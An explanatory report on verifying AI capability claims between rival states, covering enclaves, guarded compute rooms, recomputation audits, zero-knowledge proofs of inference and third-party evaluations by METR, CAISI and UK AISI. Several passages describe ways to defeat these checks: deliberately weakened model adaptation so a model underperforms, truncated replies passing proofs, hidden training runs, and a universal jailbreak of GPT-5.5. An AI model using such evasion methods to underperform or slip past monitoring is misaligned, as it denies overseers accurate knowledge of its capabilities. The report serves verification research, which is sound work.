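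In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids measuring the secret. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, in which one side proves a statement without revealing anything else. The inspectors first need a reference warhead they believe is genuine, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile. They then check whether other objects match it.

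The host fires neutrons through each object at a bank of detectors. Suppose the genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector. The host secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts, so that it ends at 1,000, and preloads every other detector with whatever number brings its total to 1,000. If the object is genuine, the inspectors see about 1,000 everywhere and learn nothing about its shape. If a dummy lets through 500 neutrons instead of 300, that detector ends at 1,200, and the difference is much larger than the chance variation of about 32 counts.

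A dishonest host could load one set of detectors to suit the dummy, so the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the other object. A host that has prepared the sets differently has a one-in-two chance of being caught each round, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through ten rounds. The detectors can be tubes of gel in which neutrons leave bubbles, so there are no electronics to tamper with. Goldston, Glaser and colleagues later showed that the method worked on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

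An enclave holds the complete secret in readable form while it works, so a flaw can expose all of it. With the neutron method, an honest and careful host never creates a readable image of the warhead. But that method shows only that two objects match, and comparing fingerprints is a far easier way to show this for AI models. Finding out what a model can do requires running it on chips much too complicated to inspect as thoroughly as the neutron method's gel-filled detectors.

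### Hardware that both sides could accept

The most ambitious remedy is to build the security hardware jointly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a separate security processor to AI chips, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor's intended uses include private tests of a model's abilities, and its designers would publish everything so that each state could audit it. This small processor could be simple enough for both sides to examine, but most of the computation on the weights and the questions would still happen on the AI chip, which is too complex for them to examine.

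The enclosure could be ready sooner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI chips would take two to ten person-years, and that operators could start using them within one to three years. These measures are meant to reveal tampering rather than prevent it. That suits a test hosted by the prover, because the verifier can throw out the score if someone has broken a seal. Evidence of tampering would help the prover much less if its weights had already leaked. The paper treats enclosures that could withstand an open attack by a state as a possible separate project.

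Inspecting a random sample of chips makes it risky to tamper with individual ones. Suppose the verifier supplies 100 chips, ten of which contain a hidden transmitter. If the prover picks 20 at random and takes them apart, it has about a 90% chance of getting at least one with a transmitter, but its engineers also have to recognise it. A flaw that the manufacturer built into every chip is harder to spot, because there is no clean chip to compare it with. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the chip's layout and checking it against the published design, though they say this still needs research.

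The two states could instead rely more on physical security than on cryptographic keys. In a design that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers in an inner room, so it can trust the score. The prover controls the outer room, where it blocks radio signals, searches everyone who leaves and lets out only the agreed result, so it can be fairly confident that the weights stay inside. Neither side has to trust the other's chips or a manufacturer's signature.

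The prover would not want the verifier to leave with computers that had held the prover's weights. It could insist on destroying the computers, which would cost little compared with the value of the weights. Eight H100s cost $240,000 at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues use.

The building could be in a neutral country, which would make it harder for either government to seize the machines during a crisis. But the prover would then have to send its model weights abroad and rely on foreign police to help protect them. A site on the prover's own soil avoids this. The verifier's staff could still guard the inner room there, though they could not resist the prover's army. If soldiers did break in, the verifier would at least know not to trust the score.

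Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Even with two rooms, someone could bribe a guard or find a way to signal through the wall. The prover would also have to adapt its model to run on the verifier's computers. If it did this badly, by accident or on purpose, the model would score below its true ability, and the verifier might not be able to tell.

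## Recomputation and cryptographic proofs

An enclave's signature shows how one set of weights scored on one day. If inspectors test a model in March, they can't use the signature to check whether the prover's army still runs that model in June. Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring a model in use is difficult because the verifier has to know about every running copy.

One solution is recomputation, in which the verifier reruns a random sample of the army's requests on the tested weights and checks whether the replies match. This requires a secure room at the prover's data centre. The prover could instead attach a mathematical proof to its replies. The verifier could check the proof from abroad, but proofs take far more computing.

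### Following one request through an audit

Suppose an officer asks the army's planning software how to move fuel to a port. The model writes a reply, which leaves the data centre through a network tap, a device that copies traffic. The simplest kind is a glass splitter that diverts part of the light in an optical fibre. It has no electronics, so nobody can hide a program in it.

The copy of each reply goes to a small computer that the verifier owns but keeps in the prover's building. This computer sends the verifier's headquarters a signed fingerprint of the reply. The prover has the same reply, so it can compute the fingerprint itself and check that nothing else is leaving. The verifier collects the fingerprints but never sees the replies.

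The prover also keeps a log of each request, the reply, the software settings and the weights it says it used. Later, the verifier picks an entry at random. By then the prover can't change the reply, because the reply's fingerprint has already been sent outside the building.

The prover copies the logged files and the weights to an audit machine in a sealed on-site room. The machine checks that the weights match the hash commitment from the March test and that the logged reply matches its fingerprint. It then runs the request again and compares the new reply with the logged one. Only a signed "pass" or "fail" leaves the room, so the verifier learns neither the weights nor the army's plans. Both sides have to trust this machine, and Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters of chips that the two states can guard together.

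Checking a reply takes less computation than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but an auditor who already has the reply can feed the model all the text at once. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that chips often process three to five times as many tokens per second this way.

Training is harder to rerun. The prover would save the weights at regular intervals, and the verifier would pick two consecutive copies and repeat the training steps between them. A run on 32,000 chips does 533 chip-hours of work every minute, so an audit room with 100 chips would need more than five hours to repeat one minute of that run.

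A matching result also doesn't prove that a program is harmless. A supposed weather simulation could contain a small training run and still give the same output every time. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an unsolved problem.

### How many audits are enough

If a fraction *f* of the log entries is false and the verifier audits *n* entries at random, its chance of picking at least one false entry is:

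chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1% of the entries are false, a random audit of 3,000 entries will include at least one false entry about 95% of the time. This probability is nearly the same whether the log has a million entries or a billion, so auditing a large site needn't take more work than auditing a small one.

But at a site that answers ten million requests a day, falsifying 0.1% of the log still means 10,000 false entries a day. If the prover used a forbidden model for only one of those requests, 3,000 audits would have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Random audits are therefore good at catching an army that routinely uses a different model, but they would probably miss a single use to design a pathogen.

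Secret training is easier to catch because it takes so much computing. Suppose it uses 10% of a site's chip time and the prover hides this with false log entries. If the verifier picks entries at random, in proportion to the chip time they claim, auditing 29 entries gives a 95% chance of including at least one false one.

### Why an honest rerun can disagree

The same model can give different replies to the same request even when nobody has cheated. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

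The order in which AI chips add numbers affects rounding, and it depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chips are handling at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran the same input through a Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different outputs. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too.

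Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove most of these differences, as long as the model, program and type of chip stay the same. The auditor can then require an exact match. DiFR is for cases where the two sides' equipment differs.

One recomputation method relies on how a language model's output is sampled. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the prover and the auditor start from the same random seed, they add the same random numbers, so any difference in the tokens picked must come from the scores.

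The auditor runs the logged reply through the model and measures how far each logged token scores below the auditor's own top choice. If "port" scores 14.02 and "harbour" scores 14.01, rounding is a good explanation for "harbour" appearing in the log, but it is unlikely to explain a token that scores five points below the top choice. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the range from honest runs.

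Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each set-up. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. When they rounded the model's weights to four bits, which makes it cheaper to run, DiFR detected the change almost perfectly within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Rounding only the model's working memory to eight bits was subtler and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

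The method worked less well when honest runs came from a mixture of chips. For the largest model, it could no longer reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of word choice. When the auditor used the same kind of chip and software as the prover, the method again needed only a few thousand tokens. An audit room should therefore match the prover's equipment as closely as possible.

A false-alarm rate of 1% would be too high if the verifier judged each audit on its own. An honest site would produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 audits. A site where one entry in a thousand was false would produce about as many false alarms, but only about three real violations. The verifier would need to rerun suspicious entries under stricter conditions before accusing anyone.

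The experiments also tested only two kinds of cheating, altering a model's settings and rounding its numbers. They didn't test a model that had secretly been given a little extra training. Such a model might give the same replies as the declared one to nearly all ordinary requests. The auditor would then have to check one of the few requests where the replies differed, which brings back the problem of rare violations.

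A more sensitive version of DiFR compares compressed records of the model's internal activity and can detect four-bit rounding from two tokens. But it shows only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A prover could generate the reply with another model, then run it through the declared model to record the right activity. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions for critical applications. Both require the weights, so the audit has to take place in a sealed room.

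### Proving a reply without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that room. Physicists have used the idea before to compare warheads without measuring their design. For an AI model, the prover first commits to the weights, then proves that those weights produce exactly the given reply from a given request and random seed. The verifier sees the request, the reply and the proof, but not the weights.

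Checking such a proof can be much quicker than repeating the calculation. A model's work is mostly multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. A verifier can check a claimed answer *Y* = *XW* by picking a random list of numbers *r* and testing whether *X*(*Wr*) equals *Yr*, which takes only 300 million multiplications. These proof systems use arithmetic in which each number has about two billion possible values, so a wrong answer passes at most about once in two billion tries.

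The verifier can't do this test directly, because *W* contains the secret weights. Instead, the prover commits to the weights and the intermediate results, and the proof shows that they satisfy the equations. The random numbers are derived from a hash of the commitments, so the prover can't choose the numbers first and then invent results to fit them. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) builds a proof of this kind for each part of a model and merges the proofs into one.

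In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues applied zero-knowledge proofs to evaluations, so that a developer could publish a score with evidence that a particular secret model had produced it. This would suit a floor claim, which says that a model has at least a certain level of capability. For a ceiling claim, which says that it has no more than that, the verifier would still have to worry that poor elicitation had lowered the score. The prover also has to see the test questions to run them, whereas an enclave is meant to hide them from the prover.

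### What proofs cost now

Proofs have become much cheaper in two years, though they still take many times as long as running the model.

| System | Largest model | Cost of proving | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one pass through the model, plus 986 to commit | Yes |
| ZK-DeepSeek (2025) | 671 billion, parts only | 57 hours for one multiplication of two tables | Yes |
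| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 41–50 times as long as running the model | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion | 71–93 times as long as reading the same text | Yes |

The zkLLM figures are the ones Karvonen and colleagues cite. Wang's system, ZK-DeepSeek, ran on ordinary processors and has not proved a complete reply from the model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for 6.4 cents. Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

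FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has handled the largest complete model of the four, Llama 4 Maverick. The model uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed for the proof. Solberg reports that FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100. The overhead in the table comes from Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Anthropic has also published the code, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), so a rival can examine it before relying on it.

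A government could afford these costs for an important test. At Sable's price, proving one hacking attempt of 50 million tokens would cost about $780, and 3,000 attempts about $2.3 million. Sequence length is a bigger obstacle. Sable has proved sequences of up to 16,384 tokens and FlashProve up to 1,024, and the cost per token rises as sequences get longer.

Proofs also differ in how much of a reply they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, although an optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as complete. A prover could therefore support a false ceiling claim by stopping the model before it solved the problem. Sable's proofs cover every token and the stopping rule.

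But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model. Sable is therefore useful mainly for models whose weights are already public, which a rival could download and test.

Both systems also produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model, because the rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic is hard to express in a proof. Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so the conversion seems to reduce ability only slightly. Song objects that the proof describes a substitute for the model people are using. Two governments could address this objection by testing the whole-number version and requiring the prover to use it, but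 the prover would have to accept a slightly different and perhaps slower model.

Researchers are also developing zero-knowledge proofs of training, including one for large language models in *zkLLMPoT* (2026).

### Proving only a sample

Random sampling can also reduce the computing needed for proofs. If a proof takes 80 times as long as the reply, proving every reply is impractical. Proving 3,000 out of a million adds about 24% to the computing, and proving 3,000 out of 100 million adds only 0.24%. The verifier would still need the network tap, because otherwise the prover could leave inconvenient replies out of the log. The verifier would also have to see the chosen requests and replies, unless the proof hid those as well, so an army would probably prefer the sealed room.

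*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking only part of the calculation behind each reply. The prover commits to all the intermediate results and reveals a few that the verifier picks. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the prover also has to reveal the weights used at those points, so a rival could collect more of them with every check.

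*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves a random selection of a model's layers, the stages that process the text one after another. The method has handled a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, though in only one run. If one of those layers were altered and the verifier checked eight, the chance of detection would be one in ten. A company that swaps in a cheaper model is easy to catch because nearly every layer changes, but a state that wanted its model to fail a weapons test might need to change only one.

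Song's system checks samples of the model as it ordinarily runs, without converting it to whole numbers, but it too is designed to catch companies that cut costs. At its default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computing for every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes about 2,070 samples instead of 315. Song also explicitly excludes small changes to the output by someone who runs the full computation, and a rival government would be willing to run all of it if it could change the answer.

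If the prover's own commitments determine which parts the verifier checks, the prover can cheat by making small changes and trying again until the sample misses the false part. A treaty could prevent this by having the verifier choose the sample after the prover has committed.

### Work that never passes the tap

Recomputation and cryptographic proofs can show that the entries in a log are true, but not that the log is complete. Baker and colleagues separate the task of checking the computing a state declares from the task of making sure there is no other large-scale computing.

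A tap at the edge of the building records only the data that passes through it. Data could also leave through a second cable or on a drive that someone carries out, and a secret training run may send nothing out for months. The verifier therefore also needs compute accounting, to check that the logged work adds up to all of the site's chip time.

Tapping the traffic between chips could reveal some of this hidden work. But Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find a way to use that traffic to show that a cluster ran only what the prover declared.

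Scher and Thiergart suggest another option, which is to let chips exchange data freely within small groups, such as 128 chips, but only very slowly with the outside. A group writing 100,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, would need to send only 400 kilobytes a second. At that speed, sending one full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take 58 days. Compressing the updates a hundredfold would cut this to 14 hours, so the limit would slow training across many groups but might not stop it.

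A slow connection would also make it hard to send the weights out of the building. Scher and Thiergart consider this a promising way to monitor a model's use, because the verifier could then concentrate on the data centre that holds it. A slow connection works best against thieves. A government that owns the model could copy it to a portable drive before the inspectors arrived and run it on undeclared chips elsewhere, and the declared site would still pass every audit.

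## Third-party testing and who could do it

People who spend weeks in a developer's offices might hear of a stronger model that audits and proofs would miss. They can read internal test results, ask staff which model they use every day, and notice when the answers don't match. Several American AI companies now let outsiders do some of this, though no government is known to have let a rival do it.

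### How far inside a tester can get

A tester with only the public interface has the same access as a customer. If the model succeeds at a task, the result supports a floor claim, meaning a claim that whatever model answered has at least that capability. A failure is harder to interpret because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and also add system-level safeguards, which are separate programs that block suspicious requests and replies.

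A developer can switch off system-level safeguards for a tester it trusts. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI with these safeguards off but the models' trained refusals still in place, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

Even a friendly government may not get to test the version of a model that customers receive. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the fix worked.

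Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses. Internal records can reveal the developer's unreleased models, and a tester on site can question the people who wrote the records.

| Access | What the tester can learn | Claims it helps with | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the model treats customers | Floor | Little |
| Interface with safeguards off | Abilities that the safeguards hide | Floor; ceiling, weakly | Misuse by the tester |
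| Fine-tuning | Abilities that extra training brings out | Ceiling | Showing others how to change the model |
| Internal records | Unreleased models, past scores, training runs | Identity and completeness, in part | Research methods and plans |
| Work on the premises | Whether the staff's accounts match the records | Completeness, in part | Most of its secrets, even if the weights stay locked away |

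Records and interviews help most with completeness claims, but the developer keeps the records and employs the staff. A state that wanted to deceive inspectors could prepare false records or put its secret project in another building. Inspectors would need to check the records and interviews against other evidence, such as the site's power use.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has had some of the deepest access of any outside tester. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It could also read the models' raw reasoning, the text they write before answering. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*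 that the team's six members received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Inspectors would face much the same question under a treaty that limited the pace of AI development. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

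METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. By its main measurement, an index that combines many test results into one score, the scores of successive models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

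In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster work by staff doesn't mean that models improve equally fast, since an engineer can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for a training run. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

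The internal records exposed a misleading statement that no test of a model would have caught. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also read a private version of that report, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with this, but it gave readers little idea how close the company was to a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

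Readers can check very little of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

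### How the assessment would look from Beijing

A Chinese official who read the assessment would learn that an American nonprofit thinks an American company is progressing about twice as fast as before. The official couldn't see most of the important evidence, and Chinese developers are among the competitors Anthropic would least want to help.

METR also did not produce the test scores itself. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models during this assessment, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR had good reason to think the company was cooperating, but a rival government couldn't assume that.

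The range of uncertainty would also worry a rival. In two years, Anthropic would make 2.6 years' worth of progress at 1.3 times the old rate, or six years' worth at three times. A cautious military planner would prepare for six, and might suspect that the redacted evidence supported that figure. But METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full disclosure might not resolve the uncertainty.

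Beijing would still learn something from the assessment. It was less reassuring than Anthropic's own public account, and it identified where its conclusions rested on hidden evidence. If Anthropic had controlled the conclusions, it would probably have wanted a different report. This is fair evidence that METR was independent of Anthropic, but a rival state would also want an assessor independent of the United States.

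Suppose the positions were reversed, and a Chinese nonprofit spent 11 weeks at Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, then reported that the company's research had not sped up, with most of the key evidence removed. Washington would be very unlikely to cancel a programme because of that report.

### How the US government tests Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are the closest thing to one state testing another's. CAISI doesn't need permission to test them, because the developers publish the weights.

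CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 shows how such a test works. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model on 16 June. CAISI, an American government office, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, using the settings Z.ai recommended. It chose a compressed version with eight bits per weight, which seems to be what Z.ai runs for its own customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up, which also confirmed Z.ai's floor claims.

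CAISI's own tests gave a less flattering picture. The figures below are percentages, and the last three columns are American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking browser software) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
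| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

All four models score so high on the science and mathematics tests that the results are little help in judging which is best. The hacking and software tests distinguish them much better.

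To compare models across tests, CAISI uses a statistical method called item response theory. In its simplest form, this assigns each task a difficulty and each model an ability, using the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's logarithmic scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, which raises a 50% chance to 91%. The points are meaningful only for the kind of task used to build the scale.

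CAISI then looks for the American model with a similar score. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, on overall ability. It matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on hacking. In the spring, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026).

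CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July, before the company was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. By the earlier rule for runs of failures, though, 41 failures are still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

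The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A tester who had stopped after five attempts would have had an even chance of missing that success, and might have supported a false claim that the model could not complete the attack.

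### What critics could say about these tests

Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the Kimi K3 report doesn't name the American models it used for comparison. Outsiders can't repeat a comparison with unnamed models, especially since the institutes ran them with safeguards off.

CAISI's comparison of safeguards also depends on how it accessed each model. It tested the American models as customers get them, including any system-level safeguards the developer had configured. It tested GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights rather than through Z.ai's own service, which it warns might give different results. Testing the weights is a sensible way to measure the risk from someone who downloads the model, but the results are poor evidence of how responsibly Z.ai runs its service.

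To measure the most GLM-5.2 can do, CAISI could have used the model's weights to train away its refusals or fine-tune it on hacking, but it did neither. Refusals probably had little effect on the scores, since GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the attack-building tasks in the safeguards test, but a determined user might still get more out of the model than the scores show.

The tester's motives can also be questioned. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek models in 2025 under a presidential plan that requires federal evaluation of foreign AI, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The evaluation found that the models complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. It also examined how often the DeepSeek models repeated narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. CAISI later measured how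 heavily another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, censored itself in Chinese. Beijing would not accept a treaty inspector who graded its models on their politics, though customers may well want this information.

Commercial interests make the problem worse. Washington has been weighing restrictions on Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. But CAISI's results don't always support alarm about China. Shen observes that the Kimi K3 findings challenged Washington's anxiety about the rapid rise of Chinese models.

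### What published weights leave out

Anyone with enough chips can repeat most of CAISI's public tests on GLM-5.2, but Mythos Preview can't be downloaded outside Anthropic. A Chinese institute could at best test the leading American models through an interface, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China. It would certainly not get the versions without safeguards that CAISI used. The United States can therefore measure the gap between the two countries' released models much better than China can.

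AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the latest British estimate of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On three new simulated networks, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

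These figures don't show how far behind China is. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but published its weights only in November, and it must have had the model for some time before that. A Chinese laboratory could also have a better model that it never intends to publish. A government that treated the gap in these figures as the real one would be assuming that China has disclosed its most capable models, which China hasn't claimed.

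Developers also publish weights voluntarily. If foreign tests of published weights lead to bans on Chinese models, developers will have another reason to keep their weights private, and the US government will lose its best source of evidence.

### When testers get different scores

An agreement would need different testers to get similar results from the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024, has tried this on models with published weights. In its first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in set-up could change the results. In a later exercise, testers used ten languages, and human graders sometimes disagreed with AI models grading the same answers.

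Recent reports have given different scores to the same model on the same test. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. Fifteen days later, a joint British and American report scored it at 24%. Neither report explains the difference. If a treaty had set the limit at 23%, GLM-5.2 would have been under it in the first report and over it in the second.

Small choices can have effects of this size. CAISI found that mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when it left out a short formatting instruction for answers that Z.ai recommends. It also says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, harness and token budget.

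The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) deals with disagreement between laboratories by sending each suspect sample to at least two of them. To stay on its list, laboratories must keep passing tests on samples whose contents the organisers know. AI testers could similarly have several institutes test the same model, along with others whose abilities are already known.

China was not among the network's founding members, and Washington and Beijing have announced no joint test of their own. If their new dialogue extends to the pre-release checks that Scott Bessent has mentioned, each side could test the same published model and compare scores. They would learn how much their methods' results differ before a treaty depended on those methods, and neither would have to reveal a secret model.

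### Why the questions stay secret

CAISI keeps some of its tests private. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include public test questions and their answers. A model can then score well by reproducing those answers.

GLM-5.2 scored 12 points below Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 19 points below it on CAISI's private PortBench. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai may have relied on tests that models had partly memorised, or the two tests may measure different skills. Z.ai can't find out which, because it doesn't have CAISI's questions. A private test is harder to cheat on, but a developer that scores poorly has little reason to accept a result it can't check.

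Test questions about weapons can themselves be dangerous. A good question about spreading a pathogen may reveal the step where amateurs usually fail, and the marking guide has to include the solution. A government may also want to hide how much its own scientists know.

Testers can avoid some of this danger by measuring something easier. CAISI's private biology test records whether a model answers sensitive questions and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answers are right. CAISI could therefore report that GLM-5.2 answers such questions more often than American models do. This result describes the model's willingness to help, but a ceiling claim about biological weapons concerns whether the help would work.

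Testers could also use harmless substitutes, such as questions about growing a safe relative of a dangerous microbe, and publish old questions after replacing them. Both would help outsiders judge the test. But a model might know about the safe microbe and not the dangerous one, and a published question can't be used again.

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem when Libya gave up its weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) left the bomb designs it found there to staff from countries that already had nuclear weapons, so that nobody learned anything new. This arrangement would be harder to copy for a biological test. The nuclear treaty recognises five states as having the bomb, but the biological weapons treaty bans such weapons for all its members, so none can openly offer staff who know how to make one. Biodefence specialists are the nearest equivalent.

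### Who could do the testing

National institutes such as CAISI and AISI have security clearances, experienced staff and the trust of their own governments. They also have the best chance of getting sensitive access to developers in their own countries. A rival state would assume that a foreign institute shares whatever it learns with its country's intelligence services, so OpenAI is unlikely to give a Chinese institute on-site access.

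Private auditors look less threatening. Anthropic, which works with SecureBio and Accenture, says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. These rules address commercial conflicts of interest, but an American auditor remains subject to American law whoever pays it. A developer that dislikes a private auditor's report can also refuse it access for the next one.

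Competitors would have the skill to test each other. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. If two companies in the same country struggle to agree on testing products that anyone can buy, Chinese and American companies will find it much harder to agree on testing secret models.

A neutral state would be easier for both sides to accept. Singapore's institute has already put its own questions to a closed Google model inside a secure enclave. But a small country depends on larger ones for trade and chips, so either government could pressure it. It would probably also need other countries to supply the most sensitive questions about weapons, and those countries would have to trust it to keep them secret.

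Unlike the other possible testers, an international secretariat could have a legal right of access that a developer can't withdraw. It wouldn't need many staff. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, examining ten developers four times a year would take about 24 full-time specialists, fewer than the 40 people allowed on one test-ban inspection. They would be hard to recruit, though, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them far more.

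Nationality would be a harder problem. If an AI treaty copied the test ban's rule against inspectors from the accusing or accused state, a dispute between the United States and China would exclude many of the people who know how to test an advanced model. A secretariat would probably do better to have American and Chinese specialists work in pairs, with someone from a third country in charge. Each could object if the other set up a test in a way that made the model look weaker or stronger than it was. They would also learn a lot about each other's models, so the host would want to limit what they could take away.

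### Measurements or verdicts

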